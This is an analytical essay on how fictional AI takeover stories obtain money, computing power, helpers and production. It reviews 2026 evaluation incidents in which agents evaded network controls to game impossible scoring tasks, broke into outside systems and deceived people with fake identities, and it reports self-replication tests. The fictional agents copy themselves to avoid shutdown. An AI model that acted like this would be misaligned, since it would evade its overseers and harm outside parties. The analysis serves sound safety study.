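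The agent, Clawd, begins by switching on the lights. Then it builds an app from a phone conversation, and its owner lets it answer customers' emails and fix the bugs they report. He gives it control of the screen, his social media accounts and a prepaid card with $2,000 for advertising. Each decision saves him work, and sales go up. One evening, for fun, he starts two more copies and leaves all three talking in a group chat.

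By morning there are 87 agents. The original three have concluded that agents like themselves are worth preserving, and that one small computer is a bad place to keep them because the owner could turn it off. They have rented cloud servers, passed on everything the first copy had learned, and opened new businesses under names the owner doesn't recognise. Soon there are more than a hundred agents, and they discuss moving to cryptocurrency so that they no longer need the owner's money. He made $1,000 the day before and has made $10,000 before noon today, and he decides to leave the computer plugged in for a few more days.

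Everything the owner provides was *available* in early 2026. The overnight growth is *stretched*, because renting servers is cheap but running the model on them is expensive. The owner was already paying for ten Claude subscriptions, at $200 a month each, before the extra copies. Even at one subscription per copy, 87 copies would cost $17,400 a month, far more than the card held. Payment companies also usually take days to pass on a shop's earnings.

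The Clawds in this story also multiply without copying a model. Each one consists of instructions, notes and passwords, plus an account for using a model on Anthropic's computers. The story never mentions that Anthropic could stop the whole group by closing the accounts. The agents could switch to an open-weight model, but they would have to rent GPUs, which cost far more than the small servers they began with.

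The owner is the most important gatekeeper, and he could refuse. He knows about the copies because the chat log is on his screen, but he goes along with it because he likes the money. That is more believable than the President's speech in *Colossus*, though the stakes look much smaller to him.

### What agents did in the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations or people.

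| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Break-in from 11 to 13 July | Earliest case in April | 25 to 28 July |
| Internet access | Closed off; agents got around the controls | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Systems reached | Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's own research systems | Systems of three organisations | GitHub accounts and messages to real people |
| Who ended it | Mostly the end of the test runs; OpenAI's staff shut down later activity | One model stopped itself; a later review found the rest | AISI's staff, within about an hour of an alert |

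The testers ran all three tests without the filters that products usually use to block dangerous requests, because they wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

OpenAI describes its case in an August 2026 technical report. It was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model it never meant to release. The agents had no internet connection, but they could fetch software from an internal package store.

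Trouble with the store had begun in May, when agents in training runs left notes there asking one another for files they couldn't reach. Late in June, agents in ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. Staff then found the intrusion, repaired the store and restarted cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

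The next day, new agents found another way to leave notes. Two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the store. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs have no solution by the permitted method. The agents were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway.

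The agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked from material on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They found Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally made public, shared them with the others, and used them along with flaws in the company's systems. About 700 agents joined in. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's workspace at the cloud company Modal and used it to relay traffic. This resembles the hijacking of computers in P-1's and Clippy's stories, though on a tiny scale.

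Nobody at OpenAI stopped the break-in while it was going on. Activity fell on 12 July because many runs had reached their end, including those of every coordinating agent the investigators identified, and because the search had produced little of use. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI wrote to it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's staff did not realise that the company's agents were probably responsible until 20 July, when, after an alarm about its internal systems, they matched the stolen passwords. By then, agents in other runs had gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research machines. OpenAI shut down ExploitGym on 20 July and the research model on 25 July.

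People who examined the attack disagree about how alarming the agents' aims were. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. One of the three investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". Both can be right, since the agents were only trying to get a passing mark but broke into another company to get it. The investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, which weakens their account because that model had taken part in the attack.

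OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations across six of these runs. The models were playing a game in which they had to find hidden data on a fictional company's network. Their instructions said there was no internet connection, but Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had misunderstood each other and left one open.

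In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional one, and continued after noting in its reasoning that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 computers before the public registry removed it about an hour later. A research model broke into a third organisation, then worked out that the target was real and stopped. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed anything.

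Mythos 5's run was also a small, accidental test of the older stories. It needed an account to publish its package, an email address for the account, and a phone number for the email address. It couldn't find a free number, and its several attempts to get money for one failed. It then found an email provider that didn't ask for a number. So it got the email address that a cloud company would ask for, but not the phone number or a way to pay. However, it was treating the internet as part of a game, and a determined AI might have tried harder.

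AISI's incident involved people more directly. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, which had open internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of those runs, the models took 19 actions that their testers had not approved. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then used several fake identities to press one of them to accept the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and another member of the public, who suspected the code, opened it only in a sealed environment. Unlike the TaskRabbit worker who believed GPT-4, maintainers are expected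 to distrust strangers' code.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour, three days after the behaviour started. One agent had also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same problem, and later agents found and used its accounts. AISI cannot yet tell when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. Some of them had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible, but others misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve it properly.

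### Testing the steps one at a time

In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a separate set of tests for whether an AI could set itself up independently, which the tests above were not designed to measure. It divides the job into obtaining money and computers, getting hold of the weights, installing them on a new machine, and keeping them running there. Its 20 groups of tasks include simplified versions of passing a bank-style identity check and buying computing time from a cloud company.

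According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of RepliBench's 20 task groups, while two models had passed 60 per cent on them by summer 2025. They did best at obtaining money and computers and worst at installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI thought real attempts would probably fail, partly because an AI would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. Some of RepliBench's published scores also make models look more reliable than they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, scored at least 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups, but it had ten tries at each task and needed to succeed only once. A model that succeeds on 7 per cent of its tries would pass that way about half the time, if each try is independent.

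Other researchers have since tested self-copying separately. *SOCK* (2025) gave eight models five tasks each, and they succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts. It also graded how well the models copied themselves and how well the copies survived, and no model got past the second level on either scale.

The most complete test so far comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server, copy a model's weights and software onto it, and start the copy. Each server had one easily exploited flaw and no defences.

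| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 16 of 48 |

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it made a copy in only 15 per cent of all its runs. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, because their own weights stay with their developers. Only the Qwen models copied their own weights.

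Air and colleagues also started a copy of Qwen3.6-27B in Canada with a single instruction. It broke into a machine in the United States and copied itself there, the copy did the same to one in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. P-1 spread this way in fiction, and the experiment did it with a real program that can hold a conversation.

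The researchers had made this easy, though. They had rented every machine in the chain and put a suitable GPU in each, whereas most servers on the internet have none. The model was also small. Its 27 billion numbers take up roughly 55 gigabytes in the usual format, and Sable's file is almost 150 times larger. The agents had also been told to copy themselves. In earlier studies, some models tried to do so without a direct request when testers put them under pressure or told them that they would be replaced. But in late 2025 AISI's view was that there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to do so spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

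AI companies have stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself independently as a reason to hold it back. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed this ability as a trigger for stricter protection, but the 2026 version leaves it out. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases. Both changes came before the summer's incidents.

### Which steps have happened

The evidence from the incidents and the tests covers the steps in these stories unevenly.

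| Step | What has happened | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Getting online from a closed system | Agents did it in May and July 2026 | OpenAI's research systems |
| Copies working together | About 1,200 agents shared tools and gave one another jobs | Many identical agents with impossible tasks |
| Using other people's accounts | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, starting from exposed passwords | Same test |
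| Keeping a foothold | Agents controlled OpenAI's package store from 26 June to early July | Staff misread the first alarm |
| Inventing people | Mythos 5 did it, and the maintainer refused | Open internet, no misuse filters |
| Renting computers, passing identity checks | Models often managed simplified versions | RepliBench |
| Copying weights to a new machine | Several models did it | Undefended machines, direct orders |
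| Stealing a developer's own model | None of these incidents or tests includes a case | |
| Earning enough to pay for its own computers | None of these incidents or tests includes a case | |

The conditions make the incidents weaker evidence for the stories in one respect. Anthropic says that the filters on its released models would have blocked what its agents did, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Sable's night of thinking, however, takes place before release, on the developer's own machines, during a mathematics exercise, where developers don't use product filters. The 2026 incidents resemble the opening of that story more closely than they resemble ordinary chatbot use. They differ from it in that the agents reasoned in English, so investigators could later read the reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, although nobody was reading it closely enough at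 the time to stop them.

The two steps with no known case depend on each other, because an AI needs both its weights and an income to keep running after its developer stops paying for it. In every incident, somebody else was paying for the computers, and each agent stopped when its run ended. The attack on Hugging Face lost its coordinators this way, and none of them had rented a machine to continue on. Mythos 5 couldn't raise enough money to buy a phone number.

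The agents also did not act as though they wanted to keep running. Clawd's copies multiply because they are afraid the owner will turn off his computer, but on OpenAI's message board, coordinators looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run risky experiments to benefit the rest. Wijk and colleagues found several agents that crashed or ended their own runs by doing so.

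## What the changing routes show about how the stories were built

The AIs in takeover stories from 1966 to 2026 needed the same five things, but writers kept changing where the AIs got them. Each cell below names the system a story relies on and grades it as available, stretched or invented for the year the story came out.

| Story | Money | Computing power | Human helpers | Physical production | Cover |
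|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* (1966) | None needed | The state's computer and a teletype line: available | Staff under threat of missiles: invented | Army crews and builders under the same threat: invented | None needed |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | A research grant: stretched | 20,000 mainframes: stretched | Its maker: available | A scientist's new kind of memory: invented | Spare memory on other people's computers: stretched |
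| *Computer One* (1993) | None needed | World network: invented | None needed | World network that repairs itself: invented | None needed |
| Yudkowsky's DNA story (2006) | Source not given | Not described | One stranger found online: available | Proteins by post: stretched; nanotechnology: invented | Not mentioned |
| *Life 3.0* (2017) | Mechanical Turk: stretched | Amazon's cloud: stretched | The Omegas: available | Human laboratories: available | Shell companies and invented workers: stretched |
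| Branwen's Clippy (2022) | Stolen cryptocurrency: available | Rented and hijacked computers: stretched | People paid to hack themselves: available | Hacked drones: stretched; nanomachines: invented | Stolen documents: available; fake faces: stretched |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Sales and Wall Street: stretched | Its maker's data centres: stretched | Builders: available; officials: stretched | Economic zones: available; robots: stretched | Works openly |
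| Sable (2025) | Stolen coins, bank fraud: available | Its maker's cluster: available; the escape: stretched | Customers, blackmail victims: available | Robots: stretched; molecular machines: invented | Unreadable reasoning: stretched |
| The Mac Mini story (2026) | The owner's card and sales: available | Rented servers, a Claude account: stretched | The owner: available | None needed | The owner's accounts: available |

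Some of these grades are judgement calls. The laboratories in *Life 3.0* count as available because people do the work in them. According to New Left Review, Prometheus sets off a technology boom by gradually feeding research reports to human researchers. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Clippy takes over hobbyists' and armies' drones through their Wi-Fi and sends them to wreck the government's rival AI. Real drones have Wi-Fi, but nobody has captured so many kinds at once.

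Since 2006, every invented step has been in physical production. Six of the nine stories have one. Of the other three, *Life 3.0* leaves manufacturing to human companies, *AI 2027* has human builders put up the first factories, and the Mac Mini story ends before its agents need anything made. Writers have found real sources of money and helpers for their AIs, but none has found a real supplier that would let an AI do without people.

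### How long a service is open before an AI uses it

For a long time, new services took a decade or more after opening to appear in a story, which suggests that writers weren't watching for new ways an AI might gain power.

| System | In use from | First of these stories to use it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletype line between Washington and Moscow | 1963 | *Colossus*, 1966 | 3 years |
| DNA made to order | Late 1980s | Yudkowsky, 2006 | Nearly 20 years |
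| Mechanical Turk | 2005 | *Life 3.0*, 2017 | 12 years |
| Amazon's rented computers | 2006 | *Life 3.0*, 2017 | 11 years |
| Cryptocurrency | 2009 | Clippy, 2022 | 13 years |
| A cluster of 200,000 GPUs | Early 2025 | Sable, September 2025 | About half a year |
| Clawdbot | Late 2025 | The Mac Mini story, early 2026 | A few months |

The gaps between a system's launch and its first use in a story depend on how narrowly one defines the system. P-1's maker rents time on commercial computers in a 1977 novel, so the practice is much older than Amazon's cloud. A forgotten story may also have used one of these systems earlier. But Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggests the delay was real. When it came out in 2014, Mechanical Turk was nine years old, Amazon's cloud eight and Bitcoin five, yet he still gave his AI the DNA route from 2006.

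The gaps shrank to months in 2025. One reason is probably that there are many more stories now, so each new product soon appears in one. Another is that AI companies now make the systems the stories need, and people who write about AI follow those companies closely.

Stories have also run ahead of the technology.

| What the story had | Story | Real counterpart | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that spreads itself to thousands of computers | *The Adolescence of P-1*, 1977 | Morris worm, 1988 | 11 years |
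| A program that hires strangers over the internet for jobs in person | *Daemon*, 2006 | RentAHuman, 2026 | 20 years |
| An AI that solves protein folding | Yudkowsky, 2006 | AlphaFold 2, 2020, for predicting shapes | 14 years |
| Video calls with a fake face that fool a company | Clippy, 2022 | The Arup fraud, 2024 | 2 years |
| A government that gives a machine its nuclear weapons | *Colossus*, 1966 | None | 60 years so far |
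| A world network that repairs itself | *Computer One*, 1993 | None | 33 years so far |
| A protein machine that builds nanotechnology | Yudkowsky, 2006 | None | 20 years so far |

Of the seven cases, the four that came true all involve things software does, on its own or through a website. Two of the other three need machines that build or maintain things without people, and the third needs a government to give up control of its weapons. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and hindsight can affect which cases are chosen, but the split matches the grades, in which the steps graded as invented are mostly physical.

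### Choosing what nobody can call impossible

To show that an AI could act in the world, a writer needs only one route that works, and readers are least likely to dispute one built from things they can look up, such as couriers. On this view, the writers used ordinary shops on purpose and meant the route as a minimum. If a human can devise it using services anyone can buy, a superintelligence could presumably do better.

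Yudkowsky comes close to saying this himself. Right after estimating that his route would take a week, he writes that the whole scenario is "strictly something I am thinking of", and that he might find a better way if he had his AI's 19,500 years of thinking time. He guesses at a few, such as a rush courier instead of FedEx, or electrical fields that alter the chemistry of living things, but says he isn't smart enough to know.

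Branwen's rule of using only known machine learning is a similar restraint. He hoped it would help readers see the machine learning of 2022 afresh. Daniel Kokotajlo followed a stricter procedure in *What 2026 looks like*, which he posted in 2021, four years before *AI 2027*. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given when writing 2023, and continued year by year, aiming for the most realistic path he could manage. He did this partly to learn from the attempt, since a possibility can turn out more or less plausible once it has to fit with everything else.

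This explains the writers' choice of systems better than it explains their figures. A writer determined to leave sceptics no opening would also check the figures, which are often wrong. Prometheus earns about five times what the whole of Mechanical Turk paid its workers, and Clippy's hourly bill is nearly twice what the world spent on cloud computing. Perhaps writers expect readers to ask whether a system exists but not how big it is, which takes longer to look up. The writers also stop limiting themselves to real systems before their stories end, since readers can't look up Yudkowsky's beaker or Clippy's nanomachines.

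### The pull of a familiar detail

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that adding a detail to a claim can make it sound more likely while making it less likely. They tested whether people follow the rule that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone. The rule holds because whenever both things happen, each one happens. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy.

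In one experiment, researchers told 115 students that a health survey had picked a Mr F. at random, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second cannot be more probable, but 58 per cent chose it. For another 90 people, the researchers changed the second option to Mr F. having had a heart attack and a different man, Mr G., being over 55. Only 29 per cent chose it. Age helps to explain a heart attack only if both belong to the same man, so much of the original error came from having an explanation that linked the two.

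A motive has the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 171 students to rank the likelihood of possible findings from a police investigation of a businessman, Mr P. For half the students, one possible finding was that he had killed an employee, and for the rest it was that he had done so to stop the employee talking to the police. In the first group, 23 per cent ranked the killing as more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict. In the second, 50 per cent did, even though a killing with that motive can't be more likely than a killing for any reason. They found that a motive tends to raise the judged probability when it explains the event, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind unprompted.

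In a takeover story, a laboratory that mails proteins to strangers explains how a program could get something made. Such laboratories exist, and few readers in 2006 would have thought of them. The same goes for cryptocurrency as an AI's bank account.

People commit the fallacy even when they have money at stake or expertise in the subject. Another experiment used a die with four green faces and two red ones and paid $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence of colours came up within 20 rolls. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose a sequence of six colours over one made up of its last five, which must come up whenever all six do. In 1982 the researchers asked professional forecasters how likely a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Forecasters asked about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break gave a higher probability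 than those asked about a break for any reason.

Yudkowsky knew this research well. His September 2007 essay *Burdensome Details* opens by explaining the conjunction fallacy with a 1981 experiment. In it, 68 per cent of the subjects thought that President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers at all. Yudkowsky wanted people to feel each extra detail as a burden "driving the probability of the claim down towards zero", in the words of a later LessWrong summary. In another essay that autumn, on what he called generalisation from fictional evidence, he argued that a story can never be an analysis, because a storyteller has to choose one outcome, whereas an analyst would spread the probability over many. His main example was people who begin a discussion of AI with *The Terminator*.

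In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (2009), his colleagues Rayhawk, Salamon and others cite Tversky and Kahneman's warning that even experts become too confident in specific scenarios they can easily picture. They built a website, The Uncertain Future, that asked visitors separate questions, such as how long computing power would keep growing at its usual rate and how likely a nuclear war was, and then combined the answers. For many users, the scenario they had thought of as the main one turned out to have less than half of the total probability.

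A year later, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that they were interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". They argued in a few sentences, without describing a route, that superintelligent AIs with access to data networks and "autonomous robotics" could harvest the energy that people need to survive. This leaves out the burdensome details, but it still presupposes the robots, which are the hardest thing for any of these stories to supply. The claim is also harder to check because it doesn't say who would supply them.

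Some of the details are informative, however. A reader who learns from the 2006 story that proteins can be ordered by mail should think it somewhat more likely that a program could get things made. It would be a fallacy to think the whole story more likely than the bare claim that an AI finds some way to act. The fact about the supplier would be equally good evidence in a list of companies. The story misleads readers when their trust in the courier step carries over to the beaker step, which no supplier offers.

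### The same needs in every decade

The authors may also have had no strategy and simply used the systems available at the time, since anyone who imagines a program taking over the world has to give it money, machines and a way to do physical work. The entries for computing power follow this pattern closely, because the AI goes wherever the computers are. In 1977 they were mainframes in universities and companies, in 2017 a customer could rent them from Amazon, and by 2025 AI developers owned some of the largest clusters in the world. Methods that depend on people instead of equipment hardly change. Colossus uses threats in 1966, and blackmail is an option for Yudkowsky's AI in 2006 and for Sable in 2025.

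Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, compares the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Luciano Floridi and finds the debate over long-term AI full of hidden assumptions and values. One hidden assumption in takeover stories is that the economy works as it did when the author was writing. *AI 2027* sets its robot factories in 2028, but it compares them with a car plant that Tesla built in 2019.

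People also tend to drop the route when they retell a story. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) sort real and fictional failures by their consequences, how far people intended them, how easily someone could have prevented them, and the stage at which the fault arose. They summarize the film of *Colossus* as an AI that imprisons humanity to end conflict, and they give the same aim to the AI in the film *I, Robot* and the robots in Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands*. They mention neither the missiles nor the telephone line in *Colossus*. If people mostly remember the machine's aim and the ending, the next writer is free to choose a new route.

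This explains the sequence of routes best. It fits the long gaps, since a service may need years to become so ordinary that a novelist thinks of it without searching for it. It doesn't fit the DNA story, because mail-order proteins were not part of most people's lives in 2006. Deliberate choice explains that story better, since Yudkowsky had written about nanotechnology for years and probably went looking for a way to reach it. Tversky and Kahneman's results explain why readers find a story convincing, whatever the author had in mind.

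### Five steps at 80 per cent

If the needs are fixed and the systems are interchangeable, blocking one system only means that the next story will use another. Whether that makes the danger likely depends partly on how the chances of each step combine. Suppose a route has five steps, and any one way of taking a step works 80 per cent of the time. That figure is made up, so the results are useful only for comparison with one another.

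| Assumption | Working | Chance that the whole route works |
|---|---|---|
| One way to take each step | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
| Two independent ways to take each step | (1 − 0.2²)⁵ | 82% |
| Three independent ways | (1 − 0.2³)⁵ | 96% |
| Two ways, but all need a false identity that the AI gets half the time | 0.5 × 0.82 | 41% |
| Three ways, with the same false identity | 0.5 × 0.96 | 48% |
| Two ways at four steps, and a fifth step that works 5% of the time | 0.96⁴ × 0.05 | 4% |

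A route made of many likely steps can still be unlikely to succeed if there is only one way to take each step. If there are two independent ways, and each works 80 per cent of the time, the step fails only when both do, which is 4 per cent of the time. This is the arithmetic behind Yudkowsky's advice to imagine the AI choosing another path whenever one is blocked.

The 82 per cent holds only if the two ways fail for unrelated reasons. But a cloud company, a cryptocurrency exchange and a DNA supplier may all ask for the same proof of identity. If the AI has an even chance of getting that proof, the 82 per cent falls to 41. Adding more options then hardly helps, and can never raise the total above 50 per cent. These figures are the same whether the proof is required for every option at just one step or at all five.

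That ceiling varies in practice. Small verified accounts are cheap, as the offers on RentAHuman suggest, but an order for thousands of GPUs would be harder to place through one. Theft needs no identity check, so this is less of a problem for stories in which the AI steals than for stories in which it buys.

A shared gatekeeper can also help the AI. Suppose the 80 per cent chance of success at each step depends only on whether the AI's false identity is convincing. All five steps then succeed or fail together, so the route works 80 per cent of the time even with only one way to take each step.

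Sceptics can misuse the 33 per cent as well. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, telling the same story in ten steps lowers the total to 11 per cent, and telling it in two raises it to 64 per cent. Each figure also has to be the chance that a step works given that the earlier ones did. An AI that has already stolen a fortune unnoticed is probably good at such schemes, so its later chances should be higher. Yudkowsky calls overlooking this the multiple-stage fallacy.

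The last row of the table matters most because physical production is the step for which these stories keep inventing things. If that step has a 5 per cent chance of working, the route fails at least 95 per cent of the time, even if the AI has unlimited money and helpers. If the chance is 50 per cent, the calculation gives the whole route a 42 per cent chance of success. Yudkowsky and titotal disagree about roughly this number, and their disagreement can't be settled from the other four columns.

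### Hanson's company and Yudkowsky's spare routes

In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether one AI could suddenly pull ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky's institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI quickly making itself far more capable.

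Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools good for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can burst out and "take over the world" by undercutting nearly every industry. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's closest real example of UberTool was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be used to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because good tools take a few big insights and thousands of small ones from a large community of makers and users. He asked why, if nobody would believe in UberTool, anyone should believe in a small team of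 AIs, or a single AI, that does the same.

He then listed conditions that decide how far a winner pulls away from its competitors. One is whether firms need inputs from each other, because suppliers then share in the winner's gains. Another is how quickly information leaks. Both conditions work against a takeover route that depends on purchases, though neither man was discussing mail-order DNA at this point. An AI that buys chips, proteins and labour makes its sellers richer, and they sell the same things to everybody else. In a later chapter, "Dreams of Autarky", Hanson argued that futurists habitually overestimate how self-sufficient a small new system could be. The nanotechnology in these stories is an extreme case, because a system that starts in one beaker has to replace the world's factories.

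Yudkowsky accepted the conditions on Hanson's list and added some of his own. The main one was how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. He thought that this, together with the way early wins make later ones easier, was why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also suggested that an AI could seize the internet's badly defended computers and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams of toolmakers.

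Later in the debate Yudkowsky defended offering several possibilities at once. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* he says he tries to ask whether a future is allowed or prohibited, not what will happen. He quotes an observation that lawyers avoid offering a jury several motives for a murder, even though a claim is more probable when it can be true in several ways. He also checks whether an argument still makes some sense when shortened to fit on a T-shirt, which suggests that it doesn't depend on all its details being right at once. In one slogan he compares humans, who have only four times the brain volume of chimps, with an imagined AI that suddenly has a thousand times as much power.

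Yudkowsky's T-shirt arguments cover how clever an AI might become, but not how it would get anything made. The week-long timescale also has a different basis here. In 2006 the week had to include deliveries as well as thought. In 2008 he argued that an AI that takes off at all will probably do so in either fewer than 10¹⁵ or more than 10¹⁹ successive operations. On a processor doing two billion operations a second, those limits are about six days and about 160 years. He called this a naive version of the argument, and it includes no time for deliveries.

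Some readers were not satisfied. One complained that Yudkowsky kept treating arguments that a sudden takeoff was possible as proof that it was inevitable. A commenter who was probably Hanson put the chance of a single AI suddenly taking over the world at under 1 per cent, but added that even 1 per cent would be serious. Another sent Yudkowsky $10 in return for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligence without taking care over its goals and the world doesn't end. The bet doesn't depend on any particular route, so no fact about a DNA company could settle it.

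Spare routes do strengthen the argument if the writer can name them, if they survive checking, and if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. The routes to money meet these conditions in 2026. An AI might steal cryptocurrency, commit bank fraud, do paid work or spend its owner's savings, and there is good evidence that people manage all four. Showing that Mechanical Turk was too small would therefore disprove one step of Tegmark's story but only slightly delay the film that follows it. Human helpers also meet the conditions for small jobs.

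Physical production does not pass this test. The alternatives include mail-order proteins, a robot economy, hacked humanoids, and a virus followed by robots, and each relies at some point on technology that is exaggerated or invented. They also tend to fail together, because most of them depend on how much an AI could build without years of trial and error. If a critic rules out one, a defender can reply that a superintelligence would find something better. That may be true, but nobody can estimate the probability of an unspecified alternative. Denain and Ho propose making estimates one technology at a time, which would at least produce a figure that people could dispute.

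### Nine stories by people who read one another

These nine stories are too few to support firm conclusions about how such stories are written, and all were written in English. A Chinese writer might well choose a different route. Most people in China pay through two phone apps that tie each account to a verified name, so an AI there would face an identity check almost at once, and a story might have to begin with it.

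The nine are not independent either. Yudkowsky wrote one and co-wrote another. Branwen recommends Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" as further reading on his web page, and Bostrom adopted Yudkowsky's DNA route nearly unchanged. When several of these writers make the same choice, they may have taken it from one of the others.

The stories are also on the list because they became famous, and stories become famous partly by persuading people. If familiar details make a story more persuasive, they will be common among famous stories even if most writers never use them. Hindsight also affects the grades, because it is easier to call a step stretched after seeing how the real system turned out.

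The Vignettes Workshop could, at least in principle, provide a fairer sample. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for it, and other people wrote futures for it that hardly anyone has read. Someone could grade them all in the same way. If the obscure stories depend on the same shops and websites as the famous ones, then fame has not selected much for familiar detail. If they don't, the table of famous stories reflects readers' preferences more than writers'.
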